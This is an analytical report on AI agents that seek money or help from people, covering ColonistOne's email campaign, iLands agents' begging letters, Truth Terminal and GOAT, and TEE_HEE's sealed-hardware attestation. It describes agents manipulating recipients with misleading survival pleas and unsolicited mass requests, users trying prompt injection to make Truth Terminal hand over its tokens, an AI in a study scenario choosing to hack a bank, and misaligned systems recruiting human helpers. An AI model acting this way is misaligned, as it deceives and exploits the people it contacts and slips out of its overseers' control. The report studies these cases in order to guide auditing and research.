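The agents that sent emails are more relevant to recruitment, because they asked people for time or money. In February 2026 Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, assigned an agent called ColonistOne to market TheColony.ai, a social network for AI agents. According to *Strange new world*, a Hindustan Times interview with both of them, the agent runs on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and has its own email account. Between 1 June and 3 September it sent 2,150 emails. About 50 were story pitches to journalists. Almost all the others went to researchers. In each of these, the agent described something that had gone wrong in its own work and asked whether it had merely reinvented a result from the recipient's field and, if so, what it should read.

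Parnell set the aim, but the agent seems to have chosen the method. He called the emails "rather unexpected" and said he had let them continue because he wanted to give the agent creative autonomy. But he supplied the email account, and the agent runs only when he starts a session, so he could have ended the campaign at any time in those three months. The only evidence that he was hands-off is his word and the agent's. Like Ayrey, he benefits if his agent looks independent, since he is promoting a network for such agents. The agent's testimony adds little. When asked why it had stopped writing, it said that the logs from that week no longer existed and that its notes recorded no decision.

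About 60 researchers replied, answering 2.8 per cent of the emails sent. Some were angry, told the agent not to write again, or tried to break it. If half of the replies were helpful, the success rate was only about 1.4 per cent. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for Truth Terminal.

The emails were also very cheap, so an agent can be affordable to run even if 97 out of 100 people don't reply. Parnell pays $80 to $100 a month to run the agent, so three months cost at most about $300, or $5 per reply. A person who spent 15 minutes on each email would have needed more than 530 hours.

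The helpful researchers fit the definition of recruitment, on a very small scale. Because of the letter, they spent some time on its stated aim instead of on something else. It is unclear whether the AI persona helped. Some researchers may have answered because an AI was asking, while others may have ignored a question they would have answered for a student. Sending the same letters under a student's name would show which effect was larger.

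It is also uncertain whether the campaign served Parnell's own aim. In the interview, neither he nor the agent mentioned any new users for TheColony.ai. The best marketing the emails produced may have been the article itself, which introduced the site to a large newspaper's readers.

### The agents that asked for $20

In August and September 2026, journalists and academics began receiving emails from agents that needed money. Most came from iLands, a US platform that launched publicly on 27 July, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). Its users can create an agent with a name, a purpose and a personality without programming. Inc. Russia, citing a Nature article, reports that each agent pays for its use of AI tools with tokens and becomes inactive when it runs out. The user can buy more tokens, or the agent can try to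 earn them.

*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an email from an agent called Yun, which had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. Yun's service had received no orders in 26 days, and it described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture resembled a child. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that its writer received more than a dozen offers of research in three days, for around $25 each. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that agents also offered to describe surveillance footage and to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is.

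Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. Kgomo (2026), who had received one, asked in *When the Senders Are Machines* whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had contacted him on somebody's behalf. Tang's statement supports the second answer, though it comes from the company responsible.

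Even if it is accurate, iLands had a large part in setting the aim. The company designed agents that use up tokens with every action and allowed them to sell services. According to its documentation, which Kgomo cites, agents can have their own email addresses and contact people if their permissions allow it. A model that has an email account and is given information about its shrinking budget can write a begging letter without wishing to live. The users who created the agents also chose their purposes, which probably made some agents more likely to beg than others.

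The plea was also misleading. An agent without tokens goes to sleep, and its user can wake it by buying more. Without the $20, Yun would have stopped for good only if its user had lost interest.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, received more than 50 of these emails in a week. Nearly all began with a reference to his research, and most asked for money. The agents could have sent them without coordinating. Mint reports that iLands has more than 81,000 active agents. If one in 1,600 of them had searched the web that week for somebody who might sympathise with an AI, found Sebo and written to him, he would have received about 50 emails. The agents share a few underlying models and the same need for tokens, so they would tend to choose similar people to ask. The emails also don't show that begging was typical, since more than 99.9 per cent of the agents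 may never have written to him.

The appeals seem to have achieved very little. Sebo didn't reply, and the statistician Adrian Barnett refused an agent's request for sensitive data. iLands co-founder Lijin Chen knew of no successful partnership between a scientist and an agent. Several journalists responded with critical articles, and iLands then added an unsubscribe link, so the recipients changed the senders' behaviour more visibly than the senders changed theirs.

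According to Inc. Russia, Tang estimated that users still bought about 80 per cent of the agents' tokens. Payments from strangers and from other agents can therefore account for at most about a fifth. The agents depended mainly on the users who had made them. If some of these users paid because their own agent pleaded with them, they would be better examples of recruitment than anyone who received an email, but nobody appears to have asked them.

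| | Crustafarianism | ColonistOne | iLands agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the aim | Unknown; the operator may have asked for a religion or just for attention | Parnell, who wanted marketing | iLands, through the token budget, and the users |
| Who chose the method | The model, by the operator's account | Apparently the model, with Parnell's tolerance | Apparently the models, with tools from iLands |
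| Who responded | Other agents, and people who shared screenshots | About 60 researchers | Mostly annoyed recipients and journalists |
| What it achieved | 51 subscribers in its forum section and worldwide publicity | Some expert advice and a newspaper interview | No known research partnership |

In the experiment where Claude raised more money than professional canvassers, the participants had already agreed to a conversation, so the failure of the begging agents doesn't contradict that result. An email from Yun first had to get past a spam filter and catch a busy reader's attention. No one has published how many recipients opened the emails, so most of these agents may never have had a chance to persuade anyone.

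## Records and experiments that can separate the contributions

According to ColonistOne, the logs that might explain why it stopped writing to researchers no longer exist. Outsiders have seen Truth Terminal's posts and some transcripts, but not the rejected drafts. Better records would settle many disputes over who wrote, chose and posted a text, but finding out whether people would have acted without it requires experiments.

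### What an operator would have to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that investigators need after an agent causes harm. Developers should keep all inputs and outputs of the model and of the surrounding software, such as filters. They should also record the model version, the temperature, the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws), every change to the system, and how the agent gained access to each tool. An investigator can then try to rerun the model under the original conditions.

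Their list has no entry for a person who picks among the outputs, so the operator of a persona like Truth Terminal would also have to store the rejected drafts, who made each choice, and a reason noted at the time. A reason recalled months later is of little use, because by then the operator knows which post made money.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, also recommends recording where all outside data came from, since some of what influenced an agent may no longer exist after the incident. For Truth Terminal, that means recording the source of the users' messages that the software put into the prompt, because users can later delete them from X.

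| Record | Disputed point about Truth Terminal | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with dates | Whether Ayrey nudged the model towards Andreessen, as Blockworks guessed | Any mention of Andreessen in Ayrey's prompts before the first reply to him |
| Incoming messages | Whether the model took up GOAT before anyone pressed it to | The first message and the first draft that name the token |
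| All drafts, including rejected ones | Whether every branch really promoted coins in October 2024 | The share of that day's drafts about coins |
| Who chose, and why | Whether Ayrey only removed harmful drafts or also steered | How often he rejected a harmless draft, and for what reason |
| Account access | Whether a person typed the misspelt post of 20 October | A draft with the same spelling, stored before the post appeared |
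| Wallet access | Who moved most of the grant out of the wallet | A list of people with the private key, and who signed each transfer |
| Filter changes | Whether the filter or a change in users' messages reduced the talk of coins | Drafts from the same messages with the filter on and off |
| Training data | Whether a sampling error produced the crude voice | The number of copies of each chat in the training set |

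Reports conflict on how closely a person supervised the account, and a week of access logs would probably settle that too. The crypto news site ForkLog writes that a human operator even decides whom the bot interacts with. A copy of the draft saved before publication would have been much better evidence about the post that misspelt "groups" as "grouops" than Ayrey's general explanation of typing errors.

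Operators' records can't answer every question. ForkLog reports that the wallet that created GOAT also launched a coin named after Gospodin, Truth Terminal's fictional pet. The wallet's owner evidently followed the account closely, but the blockchain shows only the wallet's address. Ayrey's logs could show who first told the model about GOAT, though that user may not have created it.

The text would take little space to store. Twenty posts a day, with fifty drafts of 280 characters for each, come to about 100 megabytes a year, a fifth of the size Ayrey gave for his training data. Prompts would add to this, and agents that browse the web produce far more text.

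Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days. Under that rule, the prompts from the talks with Andreessen would have been deleted in early August 2024, two months before GOAT gave people a reason to look at them. The six-month minimum mentioned in *Beyond Predictable Paths* would have been long enough. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where an agent's tasks or tools make serious incidents more likely, which would surely include a persona with a crypto wallet.

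### Logs that the operator cannot rewrite

An operator with a financial interest might edit the log. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls the computer can alter an ordinary software log afterwards, and an operator has the same access. A simple defence is to publish a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each day's hash can include the previous one:

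h(t) = Hash( h(t − 1), records of day t )

Ayrey could have posted such a code every evening without revealing any drafts. If he later changed one rejected draft from July, the codes for that day and every later day would no longer match the ones he had posted.

This method protects the log from later changes but doesn't make it complete. An operator could generate forty drafts on another computer and log only the one he wants. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a similar gap in the system it presents. The system can prove that an output came from a declared model and configuration, but the host, meaning whoever runs the computer, can still choose which outputs to reveal. The paper gives Truth Terminal as an example of an agent that depends on its host in this way.

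They also propose using public randomness services, which publish unpredictable numbers at fixed times, to stop a host from passing off old outputs as new. The same services could limit cherry-picking if the operator had to publish a hash of the prompt and then take the seed from the next public number, since he couldn't keep trying seeds until he liked the result. He could still test prompts on a private copy of the model and submit the one most likely to give him what he wanted.

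### The pet rock experiment

In October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots, two groups that work on crypto technology, tried to prove that nobody was typing an AI account's posts. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes the account, TEE_HEE, as a response to accounts like Truth Terminal, whose operators may relay the model's words faithfully but can't prove it. The developers ran TEE_HEE in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the owner of the machine cannot read or alter while it runs. The experiment worked as follows:

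1. The developers gave the sealed program the address and password of an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, generated a new password and changed the old one.
2. Using a browser inside the sealed environment, the program logged in to X, changed that password too and linked the X account to the email address. It then removed any phone number and connected apps and ended all other sessions, so the developers had no way back in.
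3. The processor produced a signed certificate, called an attestation. It contained a hash of the entire software image, the name of the X account and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel, the manufacturer.
4. The program obtained a digital key for reading and posting on X, and posted every 30 minutes.
5. Anyone who doubted the claim could inspect the published source code, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate.
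6. After seven days, the program was to reveal the passwords so that the developers could recover the account.

If the hardware and the code were sound, none of the developers could have logged in and typed a post during those seven days. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested similar certificates with OpenClaw agents. The researchers altered the program, the certificate or the agent's response in 210 trials, and the checks caught every change. Their server cost 19 cents an hour, or about $140 a month, which is over 18 times the price of an ordinary one. Truth Terminal's grant would still have paid for it for decades.

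TEE_HEE's certificate did not cover the model's answers, which came through OpenRouter, an outside service that passes requests to various models. The developers acknowledged that they were trusting it. Grigor and colleagues offer a partial solution in which a third party, the notary, takes part in the encrypted connection to the model's provider. The notary can't read the messages, but it signs a record of the exchange, so the host can't substitute a different answer without invalidating the proof. In their tests, the first request to GPT-4o took 3.3 seconds instead of 2.2, and the 32nd in a session took 7.3 seconds. These delays would hardly matter for an account that posts every half hour, but everyone would still have to trust the provider.

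This kind of certificate doesn't show whose aims an agent serves. People chose TEE_HEE's model, wrote its software and decided how often it would post. A program instructed to "praise our coin in every post" could get an equally valid certificate. Jin and colleagues built a system in which the developer's prompt stays secret, because the certificate covers only the safety filter and the software around it. They warn against treating the certificate as proof of safety, and one of the filters they tested caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. Ayrey's own filtering would be even harder to certify, because it depends on a person's judgement and there is no code to check.

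People can also influence a sealed agent by writing to it. Allen and colleagues note that trusted computing can confirm which website data came from, but not that the data is correct. It could confirm that a message came from X, but not whether a fan or the operator's second account sent it. The developers could also have started twenty sealed agents and publicised only the funniest.

The certificate does not show why the audience responded. According to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, someone created a memecoin called $TEE 34 minutes after the developers announced the experiment. The account was then about an hour and a half old and, at one post every half hour, had probably posted three or four times. The token's creator more likely saw a chance to profit from the announcement than was won over by the posts. Nous Research said it had no connection with a token.

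Without such a certificate, we don't know whether anyone interfered with an AI, so Nous Research went too far in concluding that an AI without one is "just a sophisticated puppet". Even an agent with a certificate may be following its developers' instructions exactly.

### Five experiments

To find out what a contributor added, we have to change that contributor and hold the others constant. The table gives five ways to do this. A confounder is another difference between the groups being compared that could explain the result.

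| Experiment | Contribution it isolates | Outcome to count | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a random draft or the operator's choice | The operator's selection | People who complete a requested task | Popular posts attract readers to later ones and enter the model's prompt |
| Swap the model behind the same persona | The model | People who complete the task, with the same prompt and random drafts | The prompt may suit one model better |
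| Have a human write in the same voice | Machine authorship of the text | Completed tasks per message | The human writer's talent |
| Label the same text as AI or human | The audience's belief about the author | Time or money given | Readers who miss or disbelieve the label |
| Remove the financial reward | The audience's profit motive | People who still act, and who continue a month later | Traders also spread posts, so fewer people see them |

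In the selection experiment, someone other than the operator should first remove hateful or dangerous drafts from both groups. Otherwise the random group would include messages that hardly any operator would publish, and the result would combine the effect of rejecting those messages with the effect of choosing well among the rest.

The swap experiment could separate Llama's ability from Ayrey's training. If the plain Llama model he started from did much worse than his fine-tuned version under the same persona, the difference would be due to his training. Fine-tuning two different base models on the same texts would test how much the choice of model mattered. Both tests work only if the operator doesn't rewrite the prompt or search harder for good drafts when one model performs badly.

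The human writer should produce as many messages as the model, at about the same length and speed. In the Oxford debate experiments, the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as its human opponents. The writer should also avoid copying the persona's existing jokes, because the human group would then include part of the model's contribution.

Researchers have already tried the label experiment with political messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports a 2025 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the text, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Although 94.6 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on their attitudes or willingness to share the message.

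A joke account might give a different result, because being an AI is part of the joke. GOAT's fall of nearly 60 per cent after the typing error doesn't isolate the effect of authorship labels, because there was no control group. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reported a few days later that GOAT had fallen nearly 17 per cent and Fartcoin more than 30 per cent in a single day, so large drops also occurred without a new scandal about authorship. A proper test with Truth Terminal could use only true labels, telling half the readers that an AI wrote the post and the other half that a human selected it.

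Removing the reward is the hardest of the five on a public network, because an outsider can issue a token at any time, as happened with TEE_HEE. Private messages would work better. The researchers could use them to ask for help with a task that nobody can profit from, and compare the response with that of a group who could earn something.

### A worked design with 3,000 people

Suppose a persona asks each participant to spend ten minutes labelling old photographs for a public archive. The model writes ten drafts of the request for each person. One group receives a draft picked at random and the other receives the operator's favourite. The researchers count who completes the task within a week, and expect 3 per cent in the random-draft group and 5 per cent in the other.

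The required number of people per group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. With response rates of 0.03 and 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 people per group.

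| Response rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% against 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 2% against 3% | 3,800 |
| 3% against 4% | 5,300 |
| 3% against 5% | 1,500 |
| 3% against 6% | 750 |

If 45 people in the random group and 75 in the operator-selected group complete the task, the operator's selection added an estimated 30 helpers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in rates is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The other 45 helpers in the operator-selected group would probably have helped with random drafts too. Some of them might have responded to a plain request without a persona, so the study needs a third group that receives only that request. If 2 per cent of that group helped, the persona with random drafts would have added one percentage point. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 3,800 people per group.

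At ten seconds per draft, the operator would need almost 42 hours to read the 15,000 drafts for his group. He could instead choose 30 messages and send each to many people, but readers of the same message tend to react alike, so each additional reader adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readers per message and ρ measures how similar their reactions are. With 100 readers per message and ρ at 0.01, each group needs about 3,000 people. The operator then reads 300 drafts in 50 minutes.

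A larger version could also test whether selection helps a fine-tuned model more than a plain one. This requires four groups, one for each combination of model and selection method. Detecting a two-point difference in how much selection helps the two models takes about 3,000 people in each group, or 12,000 in all. The result might be quite different for another persona, task or audience.

### Strangers who have not consented

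People who receive an unexpected request from a persona haven't agreed to take part in research. If the 3,000 people in the first design were strangers, 120 might help and the other 2,880 would only lose time, a total of 24 hours at 30 seconds each. The researchers who received begging letters from iLands agents showed how unwelcome such messages can be.

A fairer approach is to ask people in advance whether they are willing to receive messages from experimental accounts, and to tell them that an AI may write some of the messages. They can leave at any time and learn the exact purpose at the end. Volunteers are probably more helpful than strangers, so their response rates will be too high to apply to the general public. The comparison between groups is still fair, although selection might have less effect on people who are ready to help anyway.

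Researchers shouldn't issue a tradable token as part of an experiment, because some participants would lose money. They also shouldn't secretly swap the model behind a companion that somebody loves. The protests over GPT-4o show how much distress a model change can cause, so participants in a swap experiment should know beforehand that the model may change.

Sealing an account could also harm strangers, because the operator can no longer stop an abusive post. TEE_HEE's developers could only switch off the whole machine. A better arrangement might let a person block posts while the sealed program publishes a numbered notice for each post blocked. Readers would know how often someone had intervened, and the blocked posts would not reach their targets.

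Detailed logs also raise a privacy problem, because they contain messages from people who didn't know their messages were being kept. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions on request. An operator who publishes daily hashes can release redacted logs and still prove that the full version is the original.

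## How misattribution distorts conclusions about AI-driven recruitment

Hardly anyone who hears about a case like Truth Terminal has logs or experiments to consult, so most people rely on stories told by those who often gain something if the AI gets the credit. People who credit the model with Ayrey's work will overestimate what the next model can do alone, and those who discover that he was behind the account may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

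### How people assign causes in stories about AI

For the first study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked adults in the UK and the US to read about a fictional bank hack. A user named Henry Brown tells a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to break into hundreds of accounts. Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100 for how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Brown and without the AI. On average, 50 people gave the AI a causal rating of 80 and Brown 42.

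The later studies had about 160 participants each and changed parts of the story. The table gives the average causal ratings for five versions.

| Version of the story | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, AI carries it out | 62 | 82 | Not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 | Not mentioned |
| AI decides to seek money and chooses to hack | 78 | 48 | Not mentioned |
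| User orders the hack, developer had ignored the danger | 54 | 86 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI consists of two components | 69 and 78 | 25 | Not mentioned |

The AI's rating rose when it chose the means, but no further when it also chose the goal. This matters for Truth Terminal because the viral claim was that the model had a cause of its own. If readers of that claim responded as these participants did, they gave the model nearly full credit as soon as they believed it had written the posts, and whether the Goatse Gospel came from Ayrey would have made little difference.

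Adding a developer to the story lowered the user's rating and barely changed the AI's. The effect was clearest in the version where the user only asks for money and the developer has skipped the safety tests. That version also mentions that Brown left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, which one might expect to count against him.

Dividing the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out lowered Brown's rating from 51 to 25, although he had done the same thing and nobody had asked participants to share out a fixed total. Retellings of the Truth Terminal story usually include two copies of Claude, a fine-tuned Llama and sometimes Fi and a swarm of crypto bots, and each additional machine may make Ayrey look less important.

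People's causal ratings also differed from their own estimates of what would have happened otherwise. In the version where the developer had ignored the danger, participants put the chance of the losses at 59 out of 100 without the user and 24 without the AI. By these estimates, the AI mattered more under the but-for test, but participants rated the user as the larger cause, by 86 to 54. A general feeling that an AI caused something is therefore poor evidence about what would have happened without it.

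The rating scale can itself introduce error. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) uses a single slider, with the person at 0 and the AI or human colleague at 100. Participants can only give the AI more responsibility on such a slider by giving the person less, so they cannot record that both were necessary. Arguments about whether "the AI" or "Ayrey" was behind GOAT impose the same choice.

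Carro and Lagnado's scenarios described a crime and stated every fact as certain. Truth Terminal's followers had to guess most of the facts, and the outcome was mainly a joke and a bubble. The exact ratings probably don't apply to Truth Terminal, but their sensitivity to small changes in the story may well apply.

### Who gains from a story of autonomy

In October 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The auction house had announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, a Paris collective. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports that Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the portrait, apparently using lightly adapted code that a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat, had put online.

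Epstein and colleagues then tested how such language affects whom people hold responsible. Some participants read a description of AI art that presented the AI as a tool, and others read one that presented it as an artist. Those who read about an AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who trained it. The responsibility assigned to the curator, who picked the final picture, did not change significantly. Participants still assigned more responsibility to the human artist than to the curator or the technologist.

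Ayrey was both artist and curator in this sense. Calling Truth Terminal an agent would tend to reduce his credit for training it, but not for choosing its posts, as long as readers knew he chose them. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that artists keep their claim to authorship more easily if they can show that they decide what counts as good work. Ayrey could have shown this by publishing the drafts he rejected, but that would have weakened the story that the AI was independent.

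Ayrey's training data might also have changed how much credit readers gave him. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment in four countries with 1,802 participants. Participants generally gave a person more credit for good results when the model had been trained on that person's earlier work than when it was a standard model. Blame for harmful results mostly didn't change. If the same holds for Truth Terminal, readers who learned that Ayrey had trained it on his own chats would credit him more for the jokes but wouldn't blame him more for traders' losses.

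GOAT's holders had the most immediate interest in people believing that the AI acted independently. Lazar puts the token's price at $0.52 before the spelling mistake, and The Defiant puts the low afterwards at $0.21. Someone holding a million tokens would have lost $310,000 on paper because other traders suspected a human author. Holders therefore had good reason to defend the AI's independence, whether or not they believed in it. Ayrey observed that misunderstandings about language models could "drive the price up and down really drastically".

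A false story could also bring in new money. DL News' *The mysterious AI memecoin GOAT soars 57%* reports that Arthur Hayes, founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, "immediately aped in" (bought in a hurry) when he heard an AI had launched its own coin and religion. Hayes had recently cut his memecoin holdings, so if his account is accurate, he is a better example of recruitment than most buyers. But the AI had not launched the coin, and the claim that attracted him came from people who had misreported what the model did. He also owned GOAT when he wrote his account, so he stood to gain if the story excited others.

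Journalists also gain from crediting the AI, since a $50,000 research grant would hardly make a headline. The headline of Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* goes on to say the money was for launching a memecoin and letting the AI "free itself", but the article reports doubts about the account's independence and says Ayrey acknowledged curating its posts. In October, after GOAT had taken off, Andreessen called the payment a "research grant" to the account "and its creator" in a post quoted by DL News. By then he wanted to make clear that he had no stake in the token, which gave him a reason to mention the creator.

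People who warn about AI and people who sell tokens both have an incentive to credit the AI rather than its operator. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an essay on the risk of human extinction, mentions AI agents that run Twitter accounts and says that some agents "have persuaded people to give them tons of money", though it adds that they are not good at it. Truth Terminal fits the description, but the essay does not mention that a person held its account and wallet.

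### How much one viral episode should change a belief

The cost of a wrong attribution is easiest to see with numbers, which are all invented here. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that current models can recruit people unaided. Then an AI persona goes viral and attracts money. Such an episode has a probability of 0.5 if models have this ability. If they lack it, the probability is still 0.4, because a clever operator and an excited crowd can produce much the same result. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new belief is:

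P = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.41 ≈ 12%

The observer has learned almost nothing from the episode. Now suppose that good records rule out help from an operator and show that people acted because of the persona. Without the ability, such an episode would have a probability of perhaps 0.02. The calculation becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.018), or about 74 per cent.

| What the observer knows | Probability without the ability | Probability with it | Belief after one episode | Belief after three |
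|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and audience may have produced the result | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12% | 18% |
| The model produced it unaided | 0.02 | 0.5 | 74% | 99.9% |

Misattribution means using the lower row when only the upper one is justified. After three episodes, an observer who does this is almost certain of a claim that warrants 18 per cent confidence. The last column also assumes that the episodes are independent. A hundred articles about Truth Terminal still describe one episode, and an observer who counts each article as new evidence will become overconfident even with the right probabilities.

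A certificate that nobody typed the posts, like TEE_HEE's, would not be enough to justify the 0.02 figure, because people may still have acted for reasons that had little to do with the posts.

### Errors from crediting the model too much

An observer who credits the model with every follower will overestimate its ability. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 people helped a persona, but 300 of them would have acted without the model. The model therefore made the difference for 700 people, and crediting it with all 1,000 overstates its contribution by 43 per cent. If the designer's own jokes would have moved 800 people without the model, its contribution falls to 200 and the estimate is five times too high. The error grows when somebody applies the estimate to a new setting, where the same model may have neither a funny designer nor a crowd of traders.

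Famous cases also suggest trends that may not exist. Truth Terminal received $50,000 from one person in 2024, while the iLands agents that asked for $20 in 2026 seem to have received very little from strangers. AI persuasion appears to have fallen sharply in two years if measured by the amount raised, but to have grown sharply if measured by the number of strangers contacted. Neither comparison measures how persuasive the models were, because the operators, audiences and requests also changed.

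Another problem is that failures rarely become famous. Suppose people run 1,000 accounts with AI personas, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of going viral if models add nothing, or a 1 in 100 chance if models are skilled recruiters. Even if models add nothing, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one account will go viral, so a single famous case hardly helps us decide between the two possibilities. The total number of viral accounts would help more, because we would expect two if models add nothing and ten if they are skilled. Finding exactly two would be about 120 times as likely if models add nothing. But we can only do this calculation if somebody has also counted the accounts that didn't go viral. Similarly, to judge GOAT's success, we would need to count the thousands of tokens that failed alongside it. ColonistOne is a rare case where we know how many attempts were made,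 and 97 per cent of its emails got no reply.

Even a single persona's record includes failures. When Know Your Meme asked Truth Terminal about its plans for the grant, it replied that it would have Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then run a campaign to make him prime minister of New Zealand. It put the chance of success above 50 per cent, but Ayrey has not become prime minister. The reconstruction of the affair treats the token as a wish that people fulfilled for the model, but the model expressed many wishes. With enough of them, one is likely to come true even if the model persuades no one.

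A wrong attribution can direct defences at the wrong party. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of people who want to delete a "rogue" chatbot and overlook the humans in control of it. If X had forced Ayrey to delete Truth Terminal's model, he could have trained another on the same texts. Meta could not have prevented the affair by training its chatbots to refuse to promote coins, because Ayrey apparently started from a base model without that kind of training.

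Would-be thieves made a similar mistake. Lazar writes that many people put hidden or misleading instructions in their messages to trick the model into sending them its tokens. This attack can work on an agent that controls its own wallet, but here only Ayrey could transfer the tokens, so tricking the model was pointless and deceiving him would have been more likely to work.

### What three defences would have changed

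Identity checks, operator disclosure and market rules would each have affected a different part of the Truth Terminal case.

An identity check on the account would have revealed little, since Ayrey was publicly known as its creator. A check on whoever issued GOAT would have been more useful, because it could have identified the issuer and shown whether that person had a connection with Ayrey, which remains unknown. It might also have discouraged the issuer from launching the token, though somebody else could have issued a similar one on another website. Requiring X users to prove they were human would have removed the crypto bots, which Lazar considers part of the cause of GOAT's rise, but human traders would still have sent the model plenty of messages about coins.

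Ayrey had already disclosed part of his role. In July, he said that he approved posts before publication but that the thinking, replies and memories were the bot's own, CoinDesk (2024) reported on 16 October. Four days after that report, traders still panicked when a spelling mistake suggested human involvement. Many had probably never seen his statement, and it did not mention his questions to the model or his selection among branches. A permanent notice on the account might have prevented some confusion. A notice alongside the endorsement of GOAT, saying that Ayrey had brought up the token and asked the model about it, would have been even more useful.

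It is harder to say how many buyers would have cared. Hayes might have hesitated, but Blockworks doubted that "the average joe" cared about the human guidance, and AI labels made no significant difference in the experiment with political messages. Disclosure would probably have done more to correct the public's conclusions about AI than to reduce the trading.

By contrast, market rules requiring promoters to declare their holdings and buyers to keep a token for at least a day would have prevented the RUSSELL trade, which took about three minutes. They might also have slowed GOAT's rise, but they would not have corrected the belief that an AI was acting alone.

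Lazar discusses limits on AI agents' transactions, such as how fast or when they can trade, and expects them to be hard to enforce because agents can use human proxies. Such limits would have had no direct effect in the case of Truth Terminal, because people and ordinary trading bots, not the model, made all the transactions.

| Measure | Andreessen's grant | GOAT's rise | Belief in a lone AI |
|---|---|---|---|
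| Identity checks on issuers | No effect | Known creator, perhaps no launch | Slightly weaker |
| Full operator disclosure | Little effect, as he knew of Ayrey | Some buyers deterred | Much weaker |
| Holding periods and declared interests | No effect | Probably slower | Little effect |
| Limits on trades by AI agents | No effect | No direct effect | No effect |

None of these measures would have stopped the grant. Andreessen was spending his own money on a project he liked, and it isn't obvious that anyone should have stopped him. If the concern is that an AI might gain resources this way, the useful control was the requirement that a person approve every payment from the wallet.

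### Errors from crediting the model too little

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles in their story, so that the AI told Brown to "generate money quickly" and he decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Brown a causal rating of 93 and the AI 27. When a human had made the same vague request of an AI, the human received 51. Even when the AI explicitly told Brown to hack the bank, he received 84 and the AI 56.

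In the reversed story, as in recruitment, an AI states an aim and a person decides to act on it. Participants may have been right to blame Brown for a crime that nobody had suggested to him. But if people generally respond this way, they will tend to overlook an AI's influence when it has persuaded someone.

The reversal may also help explain why both sides of the Truth Terminal dispute found the answer obvious. The record fits two descriptions of what happened. In one, Ayrey wanted an entertaining account and the model found a way to make it famous, so the model seems to be the main cause. In the other, the model posted that it wanted a coin and a stranger decided to create one, so the main cause seems to be the stranger.

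A human operator's contribution can be large and still be replaceable, which some sceptics miss because they stop investigating once they have found the human. In the invented example, 200 people would have acted without the operator, and he added 800. If a program did his job half as well, it would add 400, and 600 people would act with no human operator.

Several of Ayrey's tasks are easy to automate. A second model can score fifty drafts and publish the best one, a filter can block slurs, and a program can hold the key to a wallet. The agents on Moltbook and iLands already post or send emails without a person approving each message. Their poor results suggest that taste and contacts are harder to replace than routine work. A program could not easily have reassured Horowitz and Andreessen in private that the bot was real. But nobody has tested how much of Truth Terminal's success depended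 on this.

A misaligned system, meaning one whose aims conflict with ours, might also use people who are eager to help. Truth Terminal had talked of paying some humans to help it, and Know Your Meme reports that seemingly human accounts asked it for work after the grant. If just one in 10,000 followers would knowingly do a favour for an AI, an account with 250,000 followers has 25 possible helpers. They might be bored, greedy or amused. Their motives matter when we ask whether the model persuaded them, but they could open an account or rent a server for the system whatever their reasons.

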